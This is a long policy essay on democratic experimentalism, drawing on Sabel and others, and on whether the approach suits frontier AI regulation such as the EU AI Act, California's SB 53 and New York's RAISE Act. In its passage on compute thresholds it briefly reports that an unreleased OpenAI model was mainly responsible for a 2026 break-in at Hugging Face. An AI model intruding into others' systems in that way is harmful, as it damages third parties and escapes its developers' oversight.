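# Democratic experimentalism as a way to govern frontier AI

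## What democratic experimentalism is

Democratic experimentalism is a theory of how to regulate when nobody yet knows the right rules. American legal scholars have developed it since the 1990s, and Charles Sabel of Columbia Law School wrote or co-wrote most of the main texts. In the arrangement they describe, a central body sets a general goal, such as safe food or adequate schooling, and firms, states or local agencies choose how to reach it. In return for that freedom, they report what they did and how it turned out. Others who face the same problem compare the results, and the goals and rules change in light of what everyone has learned. Writers on the European Union usually call this "experimentalist governance". The theory is partly a recommendation and partly a description, since its proponents claim to have found such arrangements already in use in fields as different as nuclear safety,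 child protection and the European electricity market.

### Ignorance and uncertainty

Regulators often know less than the firms they regulate. A chemical company may know how to cut its emissions and what the cut would cost, while the agency that writes the emission limit does not. Sabel and Simon (2017), in *Democratic Experimentalism*, call this official ignorance. They see it as the problem behind an older American approach, the Legal Process school of Henry Hart and Albert Sacks. Hart and Sacks assumed that firms understood both the problems and the solutions, but were held back by conflicts of interest or the difficulty of acting together. They wanted agencies to draw on this knowledge by working with trade associations and unions, and courts to defer to the outcome if the procedure had been open and responsible.

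Under uncertainty, the firms do not know either. Sabel and Simon (2011), in *Minimalism and Experimentalism in the Administrative State*, take the term "uncertainty" from the economist Frank Knight, who used it for contingencies that actuaries cannot calculate and people can only estimate by impression. An insurer can work out how many of a million customers will die in a given year, even though it cannot predict when any one of them will. Nobody can make a similar calculation of how best to teach children who start school far behind. Sabel and Simon say that decades of inconclusive argument over schooling left the opposing sides unsure of their own remedies.

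Ignorance and uncertainty need different treatment. Consultation and disclosure duties reduce ignorance by drawing out what somebody already knows. Under uncertainty nobody knows the answer, so a rule is still a guess even after the most thorough consultation. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, describe the difficulty in terms of what economists call principals, who give instructions, and agents, who carry them out. A legislature can instruct an agency, and correct it when it strays, only if the legislature knows what it wants precisely enough to recognise it. When people discover what problem they are solving by trying to solve it, the legislature has no such precise goal to enforce. Many real cases involve both conditions, since a firm can hide a good deal about its product and still know as little as the regulator about how to make it safe.

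### From Dewey to the European Union

The philosophical source of democratic experimentalism is the American pragmatist John Dewey. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he defended participatory democracy against sceptics such as Walter Lippmann (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Dewey's Political Philosophy*). Dewey wrote that policies should count as "working hypotheses, not as programs to be rigidly adhered to and executed". Whoever adopts a policy should watch its consequences closely and be ready to change it. This view rested on his psychology of habit. People form habits from experience, and these become routines that continue after circumstances have changed, until something happens that does not fit. Dewey called that misfit an "irritation" and wanted institutions that would make use of it. His model was science, where anyone may challenge an accepted belief and the parties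 settle the matter by agreeing on a test.

He said much less about what such institutions would look like. They would need rules that were open to constant reassessment yet stable enough to rely on, and a way for local groups in a country of continental size to decide for themselves and still coordinate. Sabel and Simon argue that workable ways to do this came decades later, from organisations such as Toyota's factories and the US Navy's nuclear submarine programme. Toyota removed the spare stocks that normally cushion a production line, so that any weakness in the system would show at once and workers could trace it.

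Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, combined these ideas into a theory of government. In their definition, power moves to citizens and local bodies, who can use their knowledge of their own circumstances, while regional and national bodies require them to share what they learn with others in the same position. Agencies then set national standards based on the best performance that local units report. Courts check whether the agency has actually gathered the information and shared the results, but they do not second-guess the substance. Unger (1996), in *What Should Legal Analysis Become?*, had used the same name much more broadly, for remaking the basic institutions of democracy, the market and civil society.

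Sabel and Zeitlin extended the argument to Europe. They found that much the same design had developed more or less independently in three areas of EU policy between the mid-1980s and about 2000: privatised networks such as electricity and telecommunications, public health and safety, and social policy. The member states' traditions differed too much for uniform rules, but they faced similar problems and could learn from one another's attempts. Sabel and Zeitlin define the design by its functions, so it can operate through a committee, an agency or an informal forum, provided that people set goals, compare results and make revisions.

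That makes the theory easy to apply in different fields and makes examples rather easy to find. In the founding texts, Sabel and Zeitlin describe the European institutions as their designers intended them and do not assess overall how well they work. Sabel and Simon wrote in 2011 that they were not suggesting that any of the regimes they described had proved more effective than the alternatives. They were optimistic because they thought the structure fit the problem. These works establish that the design exists in many places, but whether it outperforms other designs has to be assessed field by field.

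### The four-step cycle

In democratic experimentalism, a centre sets goals and compares results, and local units choose how to meet the goals. The centre can be a national government with states as its local units, or a regulator with firms as its local units. A body can also be both, as when a school district is a local unit of its state and the centre for its own schools. Sabel and Simon break the process into four steps.

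1. After consulting one another and outsiders with a stake in the matter, the centre and the local units settle on a framework goal. This is a general aim set in law, such as "adequate education" or, in the EU's Water Framework Directive, "good water status", together with provisional measures of whether the units are meeting it.
2. The local units pursue the goal by whatever means they see fit.
3. Each unit reports regularly on its performance and takes part in a peer review, in which others compare its results with those of units that chose different means. It has to explain what it did, show that it considered alternatives, and show either progress or a plausible change of course.
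4. The participants revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures themselves on the strength of what the reviews turned up, and the cycle starts again.

A unit gets freedom to choose its means in exchange for a duty to report. The last step separates the method from ordinary management by targets, because the target can itself be revised. A water authority might learn that its measure of cleanliness misses something that matters to life in the river, and the measure would then change for every authority.

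A conventional agency accounts for itself by showing that it followed its instructions. Under democratic experimentalism, the instructions are expected to change, so a unit accounts for itself by giving good reasons for its choices to people who know enough to judge them, and by changing course when those reasons fail. Sabel and Zeitlin call this dynamic accountability.

### Four working practices

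The cycle describes relations between a centre and its units, often over years. It depends on information produced day by day, and Sabel and Simon list four practices that produce it.

A rolling rule applies by default, but a person who sees that following it would defeat its purpose must depart from it and say so. This triggers a review, and if the reviewers uphold the departure, they rewrite the rule to match. A conventional bureaucracy punishes or ignores departures and leaves the written rule unchanged. In the EU, this duty is called "comply or explain".

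Root-cause analysis begins with an unexpected bad event, such as a hospital death, or with a near miss, which did no serious harm but could have. Investigators assume that the immediate cause is probably not the underlying one. If a nurse gave the wrong dose, for example, they ask why two drugs with similar names were on the same shelf and who approved the label. The aim is to find faults in the plan, and only secondarily to find people who failed to follow it.

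In peer review, a term used here in a sense unrelated to journal refereeing, a practitioner explains a piece of work to others who do the same job, and they question and judge it. Peer review gives people close to the problem a formal part in changing the rules, on the assumption that they know things nobody else does, whereas bureaucracies are built on the assumption that superiors know more than subordinates.

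Performance measurement tracks both whether units follow the rules and whether the rules serve their purpose. Measures can go wrong, for instance when teachers drill pupils for the test, so they are also subject to revision. Sabel and Simon want them to work as "weak signals" that help diagnose problems. They contrast this with New Public Management, a style of administration that uses similar figures mainly to reward and punish.

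These practices do not guarantee learning. Sabel and Simon concede that organisations that adopt them without meaning to change anything may get only paperwork and meetings. Other organisations use them to tighten management's control, and staff then experience them as surveillance. Even when an organisation adopts them sincerely, they will displease some good teachers and police officers who have worked well for years with little supervision and would rather not have to explain their methods.

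### One school district

Baltimore's school reforms show the cycle at a manageable size. *Perpetual Evolution* (Liebman, 2017) describes how Andres Alonso, the chief executive of the city's schools, carried them out. In districts of this type, the state and district set learning standards and ways to measure them, which together form the framework goal. Alonso then let each school carry out its own plan for improving its pupils' results. Schools with this discretion typically control their budget, the hiring and firing of teachers, the use of time and the choice of programmes. Their funding follows a formula that gives more for pupils with greater needs.

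Suppose one school puts its weakest readers into small tutoring groups while another, with similar pupils, lengthens the day for everyone. Neither head teacher needs permission, but both must show results. Alonso's administration developed reviews of schools that combined figures with qualitative judgements, and he met principals regularly to discuss how their plans were working. The meetings also covered what the district's own officials should do differently. Alonso used the results to make personnel decisions and to decide which mix of schools the district should run. Districts that follow the model fully also raise their standards to match what the better schools have shown to be possible, and pass on those schools' methods. If tutoring worked better in the invented example, the school with the longer day would have to meet a higher standard, either by tutoring or by something as good.

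Baltimore fits the pattern imperfectly. The meetings Liebman describes were between principals and the head office, so they were not quite review by peers, and basing personnel decisions on results comes close to the management by reward and punishment that he elsewhere contrasts with the method. Enrolment, attendance, test scores and graduation rates all rose notably during Alonso's tenure, but we do not know what would have happened without him. The evidence from New Orleans is firmer. A study Liebman cites compared results before and after the reforms that followed Hurricane Katrina and credited the reforms with a gain of eight to fifteen percentage points in test performance. But the gain cannot be credited to comparison and revision alone, because the reforms also replaced most of the city's public schools with charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, and a lawsuit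 accused some of these of shutting out children with disabilities.

Revision of the framework is easier to see at the federal level. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 began with crude test targets and severe penalties for schools that missed them. According to Sabel and Simon, later changes, including waivers and a grant programme called Race to the Top, moved the system towards using tests to find out what particular pupils and schools lacked.

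### How it differs from other kinds of regulation

Fixed rules with penalties, which critics call command and control, dominated American administration from the New Deal of the 1930s to the 1980s. The Clean Air Act, for example, required polluters to cut emissions to the level that the "best available" technology could achieve. Officials therefore had to identify the best technology for a vast number of industrial processes, using information that firms had strong reasons to withhold. Experimentalist regimes still require units to plan, report and accept monitoring, and often to meet a minimum standard, but their penalties are meant to produce different behaviour. Sabel and Simon expect such a regime to punish a firm severely for failing to make a plan or report its results, and more leniently for doing unintended harm under a vague standard, because heavy fines for accidents encourage firms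 to hide them.

Market-style regulation is the other well-known alternative to command and control. A regulator fixes the total amount of a pollutant, issues permits for that amount and lets firms trade them, so that the firms that can cut pollution most cheaply do most of the cutting. School vouchers apply similar thinking to services. Sabel and Simon accept that these tools have their place, but the tools require a harm or benefit that someone can measure and price in advance. A price also gives other plants little information about why one plant does better, which they would need to know to improve. Markets also have side effects that themselves need regulation, such as polluters clustering in "hot spots" and schools competing for the pupils who need the least help.

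The duty to take part in an experimentalist regime can be as binding as any other law, even though the content of the rules is provisional. Readers often class the theory as soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines that work through persuasion or embarrassment, because it relies so much on discussion, and the EU's coordination of employment and pension policy did use non-binding goals. In other regimes, a firm that falsifies its reports or persistently fails to correct its breaches can lose access to valuable markets, and its managers can go to prison. Some regimes also keep in reserve a penalty default, an outcome so unattractive to the parties that the threat of it makes them share information and cooperate.

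The theory also requires a national centre. Dorf and Sabel criticised calls for a "new federalism" in which American states would govern themselves with little national involvement. Without a centre, fifty states can each try something different, but no one has to measure the results in comparable terms, and a state that ignores its neighbour's success need not explain why. The centre imposes both obligations, so that learning from other states is not left to chance.

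### The two conditions

Sabel and Zeitlin say the method becomes possible under two conditions, which they call "arguably quite minimal". First, policy makers must be unsure how to reach their declared goals and recognise this, so that they stop trusting their usual preference for, say, more market or more planning. Second, power must be spread widely enough that no single actor can impose a solution without taking account of the others.

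A party that believes it has the answer will campaign for it, and a party that can impose its answer has no need to hear about anyone else's results. When no party believes it has the answer and none can impose one, bargaining over who gets what can turn into joint work on the problem, because participants cannot easily tell which proposal would serve their own interests. That last step is the most open to challenge, since a company may have no idea how to make its product safe and still be quite certain that a delay would cost it money. Sabel and Zeitlin note that uncertainty depends partly on what participants believe, so one overconfident regulator or firm can undermine that condition even when nobody knows the answer.

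### Frontier AI and two doubts

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model is a single system that can write, translate, program, interpret images and, with the right tools, carry out long tasks on a computer. Developers train a very large neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, on vast amounts of text and other data, then train it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Its abilities come from this training rather than from hand-written code, and developers discover many of them only by testing the model afterwards. The computing power is so expensive that few companies build these models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are among the leading developers, along with a few other American companies and Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

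The case for applying experimentalism to frontier AI initially seems strong. Developers know a great deal that officials do not (ignorance, in the sense above), and they disagree among themselves about how to keep very capable models safe (uncertainty). The EU's AI Act already works partly through general duties whose details developers and officials fill in later. However, there are two reasons to doubt that a method used to govern schools and river basins will work for frontier AI.

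One is speed. The review cycle, meaning the full time from an event or result to a changed rule in force, has to leave time for reporting, comparison, argument and legal amendment. Sabel and Zeitlin cite the EU's directive on environmental impact assessment as an example of successful revision. The 1985 directive calls for a report on its workings every five years and was amended in 1997 and 2003. AI developers release new models several times a year. It is unclear whether peers can compare results, and the centre can act on the comparison, before those models are out of date.

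The other is irreversibility. Learning from trials requires errors that people can notice, survive and correct. A school that picks a poor reading method can drop it the following year. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour, cannot recall the copies, and if a model helped someone release a dangerous pathogen, improving the rules afterwards would not undo the deaths. Sabel and Simon do not limit their theory to small mistakes, and they count aviation and nuclear power among the industries where its practices developed. But those industries had long operating records and many near misses to study. It is much less clear what evidence the developers of a new kind of AI system could learn from before the first irreversible error.

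## Setting goals that can be revised

Legislators usually set the general aim of a framework goal and leave most of its measures to officials, scientists and the regulated parties, who work them out after the law passes. This lets people correct a bad measure without reopening the political bargain behind the law. It also lets legislators adopt an aim that nobody yet knows how to measure, and the law then looks finished even though that work, the hardest part, remains to be done.

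An aim is too general if nobody could show that a unit had missed it. A factory manager told only to "keep the river healthy" could defend almost any discharge. An aim that prescribes the means is too narrow, because units can't try different approaches. A workable framework goal lets people who disagree about the means agree on whether a result is good.

Legislators may need a few years of results to get a goal's requirements right. The EU's directive on environmental impact assessment at first treated alternatives to a proposed project as a minor part of the information developers supplied. Sabel and Zeitlin recount that the Commission later found the failure to consider alternatives to be a major weakness of the assessments. The amended directive requires developers to describe the main alternatives they studied and give reasons for their choice. The amendment kept the directive's aim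 but let officials see whether a developer had taken it seriously.

### Good water status

The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, shows how exact measures can be developed for a vague aim. It replaced seven detailed directives from the 1970s, on matters such as dangerous substances and water for fish, with a single requirement that member states bring their waters to "good status" by 2015. The negotiators deliberately left the methods and values for judging "good" to the people who would implement the directive.

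For rivers, lakes and coastal waters, good status has a chemical part and an ecological part. Water passes the chemical part if it meets EU-wide limits for listed pollutants. The ecological part has five classes, from high to bad, and "good" means that the plants and animals differ only slightly from those expected in the same type of water with almost no human disturbance. Scientists sample algae, larger plants, invertebrates and fish, and divide the result for each group by the value expected in undisturbed conditions. If a simple index of invertebrate life were 18 in one stream and 24 in comparable undisturbed streams, the first stream would score 18/24, or 0.75. The worst-scoring group determines the ecological class of the whole stretch of water.

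Member states use different sampling methods, so a score of 0.75 in Spain may not mean the same as 0.75 in Finland. The directive therefore requires them to compare their class boundaries, a process called intercalibration, and the Commission publishes the results in binding decisions. Each country can keep its own method, but the boundary between "good" and "moderate" must be roughly equivalent across countries.

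Authorities manage the water by river basin, since pollution crosses administrative borders. For each basin they write a plan that describes the state of the water, what is harming it and what they will do about it. The first plans were due in 2009, and the authorities revise them every six years. One authority might improve its sewage works while another pays farmers to leave unfertilised strips along the banks.

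Much of the comparison takes place in a forum that the directive does not mention. In May 2001 the national water directors and the Commission set up the Common Implementation Strategy because they feared that countries would apply the directive in incompatible ways. Working groups draw on existing national practice to draft technical guidance, such as indicators for water quality. A coordination group reviews their work, and the water directors meet twice a year to steer the process. Environmental groups and industry can nominate experts. The participants treat the guidance as "living documents", and Sabel and Zeitlin report that regular reviews have also led the participants to reorganise the forum. The guidance is not binding at first, but the Commission and the member states can make it binding, as they did with the rules on national reporting.

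A measure can be legally binding even if it can be revised. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on plans to deepen the river Weser in Germany for larger ships. It held that, under the Water Framework Directive, a state must normally refuse a project that would lower even one quality element, such as fish, by a class. The judges could apply "good status" to a dredging project because fifteen years of technical work had given the classes definite boundaries.

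The directive has so far failed to meet its original target. The European Environment Agency reported in *Europe's state of water 2024* that 37% of surface waters had good or high ecological status and 29% had good chemical status. The figures cover 2015 to 2021 and come from 19 member states and Norway. Groundwater did better, with 77% in good chemical status. In its previous assessment, in 2018, the agency found about 40% of surface waters in good ecological status and 38% in good chemical status. States may extend the deadline to 2027, or beyond it where nature is slow to recover, and many have done so.

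The figures make the water look somewhat worse than it is. A river that improves in three respects can stay in its old class because of the fourth, and a few long-lasting pollutants such as mercury account for much of the chemical failure. The list of pollutants also grew from 33 to 45 in 2013, so later tests were harder to pass. But the agency names agriculture as the most significant pressure on Europe's waters. Authorities have long known that fertiliser and pesticides harm rivers, but limiting them is difficult because it costs farmers money. Democratic experimentalism is meant for problems where nobody knows the answer. Here it produced a common measure and an honest record of failure, but it did not overcome the opposition to remedies that people already knew.

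### The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models in Articles 51 to 56. Every developer that puts such a model on the EU market must document it, publish a summary of its training material and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers have further duties if their models pose "systemic risk", which means, roughly, a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society that comes from the most advanced abilities. A model falls in this class if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the field advances. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations (additions or multiplications).

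Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties. They must test the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to make it misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware from theft and attack. On its own, the aim of reducing risk is too general to guide anyone, because the article does not name the tests or set an acceptable level of risk. A developer therefore cannot tell from the article when it may stop reducing the risk.

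The legislators expected a Code of Practice to supply the detail. Independent experts drafted it in consultation with developers, civil society groups and governments, and published the final version in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter sets a procedure and names four risks that every signatory must examine: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over the model; and harmful manipulation of people. Each signatory writes a framework for handling these risks, defines measurable tiers of risk for each, and decides, with a safety margin, which tiers are acceptable and under what safeguards.

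In a hypothetical case, a developer might define a tier as "the model lets people with a biology degree complete a dangerous laboratory procedure much more often than they could with a search engine". It could then give the same task to two groups, one with the model and one without, and compare their success rates. It would report the result and its reasons for thinking the remaining risk acceptable to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The test measures an ability, and the developer has chosen both the test and the threshold.

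The Code is voluntary, and the Commission's guidelines on the same rules do not bind companies or courts. According to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the two documents are still the most authoritative interpretation available until a court rules. Under the Code, signatories should interpret each commitment according to its purpose, because AI develops so quickly. The AI Office can therefore argue against a developer that follows the wording without reducing the risk, though the developer can also argue from the commitment's purpose.

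### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, defines catastrophe more specifically than the AI Act does but is less specific about what developers must do to prevent one. AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

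The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each has to write, publish and follow a framework that describes how it approaches ten matters, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and risks from models it uses only internally. If it materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it has to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

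Each developer chooses its own thresholds, tests and safeguards. In the law's findings, the legislature calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" because developers' voluntary disclosures were inconsistent. But the law's requirements only list topics to cover, without prescribing a common format or scale, so two companies can comply fully and publish results that nobody can compare. Developers may also black out passages to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why.

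New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now follows California's law closely. The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same 10^26 threshold, definition of catastrophic risk and ten topics as California's. It requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, and it gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules and consider further disclosure requirements. The version that the legislature passed in 2025 also banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the replacement dropped this ban. "Unreasonable" would have been hard to apply, but the ban was the only provision that set a goal for the models themselves and not just for the documentation about them.

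There is a reasonable case for starting with disclosure. Illinois has also passed a law built on safety frameworks and transparency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American think tank's comparison of the three states' laws, calls this approach the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A legislature that fixed a test for dangerous biological knowledge in 2025 might have chosen a bad one. Published frameworks at least give it several possible tests to consider.

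California is already moving beyond this starting point. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law for certifying independent organisations that review models for safety risks and recommend remedies. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) mentions this law in its preamble and, according to LawAI, directs state agencies to propose amendments to existing law. In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards. In early December, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reported that Newsom also planned an order to help agencies implement new AI rules faster. If certified reviewers use the same tests on several companies' models, the tests will provide common measures, which SB 53 lacks.

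### Is open wording enough?

Some scholars see the AI Act's openness as a sign that it is already experimentalist. Crum (2025) argues this at length in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* He asks whether the Act will become a global standard, as the EU's data protection law largely did. In what lawyers call the "Brussels effect", companies adopt strict EU rules everywhere because they want access to the European market and find it costly to run two versions of a product. Crum expects the Act to have a more modest influence, as one of many attempts that other governments can learn from.

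Crum's first piece of evidence from the Act itself is that most of its provisions are procedural. Apart from a few outright prohibitions and transparency rules, they require companies to assess, document and justify, and leave the standards for later. He calls the result a "laboratory of collective learning". His second piece of evidence is that the Act uses two regulatory strategies at once. For "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, developers mostly certify themselves and national authorities supervise the market. For general-purpose models, the AI Office supervises from Brussels, and developers and outside experts help write the code. Crum thinks that one strategy may come to dominate, and that the EU is keeping both options open, even if nobody planned it.

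Crum is right that the Act leaves much open and that its drafters faced uncertainty. But open wording is common in law. A statute that tells companies to take "appropriate measures" can remain in force for fifty years while each company decides privately what is appropriate. Stockreiter (2025), in *The "Governance Turn" in EU Digital Policy*, examined the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms, and interviewed 16 officials, experts and campaigners. She sees significant room for manoeuvre for technology companies where Crum sees room for learning. The text fits both descriptions, and which one fits the practice depends on whether anyone compares what the companies do and changes the rules as a result.

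The two strategies do not amount to a comparison either, because one governs particular uses and the other governs the underlying models. If recruitment software discriminates less in 2030 than it does now, we will learn little from that about whether central supervision of models works better than national supervision of products. Crum suggests that good control of models could make some control of uses unnecessary, or the reverse. This may well happen, but it would shift work between two regulators without requiring either to learn from the other.

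Some of the openness looks more like an accident of drafting. The rules on models came late, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and LawAI notes that the legislators never adapted the definition of a "serious incident" to those rules. The Commission has since tried to fix this through its guidelines. This is a kind of revision, but it was prompted by a mistake in the text rather than a comparison of results.

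The model rules contain more of the experimentalist cycle than wording alone. They set a general aim, developers choose their means, and signatories of the Code report to a single office that can read all their reports together. The Act also provides for review of the Code. However, the rules lack a duty to compare. Nothing in Articles 51 to 56 obliges developers to examine one another's choices, or the AI Office to publish which approach worked better. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that the structure of the Act as a whole resembles experimentalist governance, but that no common framework connects its many channels of information, such as market surveillance and test schemes. One of the paper's authors works at the AI Office.

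Experience with the Water Framework Directive suggests that this gap may not be fatal. The directive's text didn't mention its main forum for comparison either, but officials created it within a year because they needed it. The AI Office and the developers could do the same. However, the water directors already had a duty to intercalibrate and deadlines for their plans, and they were public servants with no product to sell. AI developers compete and have reasons to keep their test results private. Crum has shown that the AI Act allows experimentalism, but so far little in it requires anyone to practise it.

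### Measuring a severe risk

Comparison needs a common measure, and the lack of one is the weakest point in all four AI instruments. There is no agreed scale for judging whether the risk of a catastrophe from a model is acceptably low. For ordinary hazards, engineers can calculate accidents per flight or operating hour. A catastrophe of the kind SB 53 defines is meant never to happen, so there is no such rate to calculate, and a run of safe years with older models is weak evidence that a more capable one is safe.

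Developers therefore measure a model's abilities and infer the risk from them. Suppose a test shows that a model helps novices with one stage of making a toxin. To turn that result into a probability of mass death, someone has to estimate how many people would try, how many could complete the other stages, how often the safeguards would stop them and how well the public response would work. Two honest teams can agree on the test result and still differ a hundredfold in their final estimate. SB 53 does not resolve this, because its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define only how bad the outcome must be. Its only standard for likelihood is "foreseeable and material".

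The same problem affects properties such as bias and robustness, which, unlike catastrophes, a tester can observe in ordinary use. Buscemi and colleagues describe an "explosion of metrics without settled thresholds" for these properties, and attribute part of it to a division between professions. An engineer asked to "assess robustness" looks for a benchmark and a number, while a lawyer reads the same words as an obligation tied to the state of the art, and neither can easily check the other's work. They expect expert judgement to decide many cases, and warn that it will vary between assessors unless people record and share their reasoning.

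River scientists can judge a stream against undisturbed ones that still exist, or against a reconstruction of what once lived there, so their definition of "good" doesn't rest only on opinion. AI testers have no undisturbed state to compare a model with. They could use the world before the model's release as a baseline and estimate how much danger the model adds, as many developers do. But that baseline shifts as other companies release similar models, and a series of small additions could each look acceptable while the total danger grows.

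### Computing power as a substitute

Legislators could not measure danger directly, so they used the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models to cover. The number of operations needed to train a typical language model is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in use) multiplied by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and far below California's and New York's. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and also falls between these thresholds.

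The measure is practical because a developer can calculate it before training starts and outsiders can often estimate it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to consider early determination, simplicity and outside verification, among other things, when it recommends changes to the definitions. A test of dangerous abilities would be closer to what legislators care about, but developers can run it only on a model that already exists, and the result depends on the testers' skill.

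A fixed threshold for computing power weakens as developers find ways to get the same abilities from less of it. If the amount needed halves every *h* months, then after *t* months a model just below the threshold will be as capable as one that originally needed 2^(*t*/*h*) times the threshold. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months for 2012 to 2023, with wide uncertainty. At that rate, a tenfold saving takes about 27 months. An ability that required 10^26 operations when California passed SB 53 in September 2025 would require 10^25 by the end of 2027.

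A fixed threshold then misses efficient models that are as dangerous as those the legislature had in mind, and as chips become cheaper, it also catches large models that are well behind the frontier. LawAI expects that models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations will very likely soon be more capable than today's best. The unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 may already be an example of a dangerous model below the threshold, but public data do not show whether it was. LawAI proposes that California apply the duty to report incidents to the developer, so that it covers all of a frontier company's general models, whatever their size. This would cover small models from large companies, but not a dangerous model that a small company trains cheaply.

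### What revision can repair

An experimentalist would accept most of these criticisms and reply that the measures were meant to be temporary. The first indicators of water quality were also crude, and people improved them through use. On this view, a legislature should choose a tolerable measure, watch where it misleads and replace it, since waiting for a perfect one means having no rule in the meantime.

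This is a good reply for computing power, because people can check the measure against something else. If a model below the threshold does as well as the regulated models in tests of dangerous abilities, the threshold is wrong, and everyone can see by how much. The laws differ in how easily officials can act on such a finding. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold without a new law, and it can also add a model below the threshold to the regulated class. A developer whose model is above the threshold may argue that it does not belong in that class. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend a new number, and the legislature has to adopt it. New York's new office can write rules to implement the act, but it too can only recommend changes to the 10^26 figure, which is in the statute.

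The reply is weaker for acceptable risk. Scientists could see that a water indicator was poor when fish died in a river it rated as good. The equivalent evidence for a developer's catastrophic-risk tiers would be a catastrophe, so revision has to rely on indirect evidence, such as near misses or tests in which outsiders get more out of a model than its developer did. Forecasts could also provide evidence. Under the Code of Practice, signatories estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. The AI Office could compare all signatories' estimates with what happened, and require wider safety margins from developers whose models repeatedly exceeded that tier sooner than estimated.

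## Local trials by firms, states and sandboxes

A framework goal leaves the means open, so the local units have to find out which means work. Freedom to choose does not ensure that they will. If every school in a district buys the same reading scheme, the district learns nothing about the alternatives. If the schools buy different schemes but each writes its own test, nobody can tell which scheme did better.

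A trial needs several units, because one school's good year may be luck. The units have to use different methods but measure their results in comparable ways. The effects also have to stay where the trial is. Suppose one town bans wood stoves to clean its air, but the next town keeps them and the wind carries the smoke across. Air readings in the two towns will be similar, so the ban will look useless even if it works. Containment also matters for safety. In 1932, US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis described the states as laboratories that could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country".

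### Plans that firms write

Many regulators let firms write their own safety plans and then check that the firms follow them. The best-known example is in food, where the plans use a method called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). The method dates from the 1960s, when the food company Pillsbury was making meals for astronauts with NASA and the US Army. Pillsbury found that it would have to destroy much of each batch in tests to be confident that the rest was safe, so it controlled the production process instead.

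Staff begin by listing the hazards that could arise at each step, such as bacteria in raw meat or metal from a worn blade. They then pick out the critical control points, the steps where they can prevent or remove a hazard, and set a measurable limit for each. In a factory that cooks beef patties, the oven is a critical control point, and the limit might be 70°C at the centre of every patty. Workers measure and record the temperature at set intervals. They decide in advance what to do with a batch that falls short, and check from time to time that cooking to the limit kills the bacteria.

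A 1996 US Department of Agriculture rule made these plans compulsory for meat and poultry plants. A small sausage maker and a large slaughterhouse can have quite different plans, and inspectors check each plant against its own. As a common measure, the department also tested products for salmonella and set a maximum rate for each type of product. When a Texas beef grinder failed the tests repeatedly, the department tried to withdraw its inspectors, which would have closed the plant. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled against the department, largely because the bacteria could have arrived in the meat that the company bought, so the test results depended partly on what other firms had done.

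Coglianese and Nash (2006) call such approaches "management-based" because they try to change how a firm manages a risk. One of their examples is Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme, which requires plant managers to assess possible accidents, write an emergency plan, train staff and explain the risks to people living nearby. It does not prescribe a technology or set a level of safety that plants must reach, so a company could write an excellent plan without reducing its accidents.

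The best evidence that planning changes results comes from laws on toxic chemicals that 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. The laws required plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing risk. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals, but not to carry out the plans. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used records from just over 31,000 manufacturing plants to compare changes at plants under these laws with changes at plants elsewhere. Comparing changes removes the effects of lasting differences between states, such as one having more heavy industry, and of national trends that affect every plant. Suppose releases fell by 40% at plants under the laws and by 25% elsewhere. Only the difference of 15 percentage points could be attributed to the laws.

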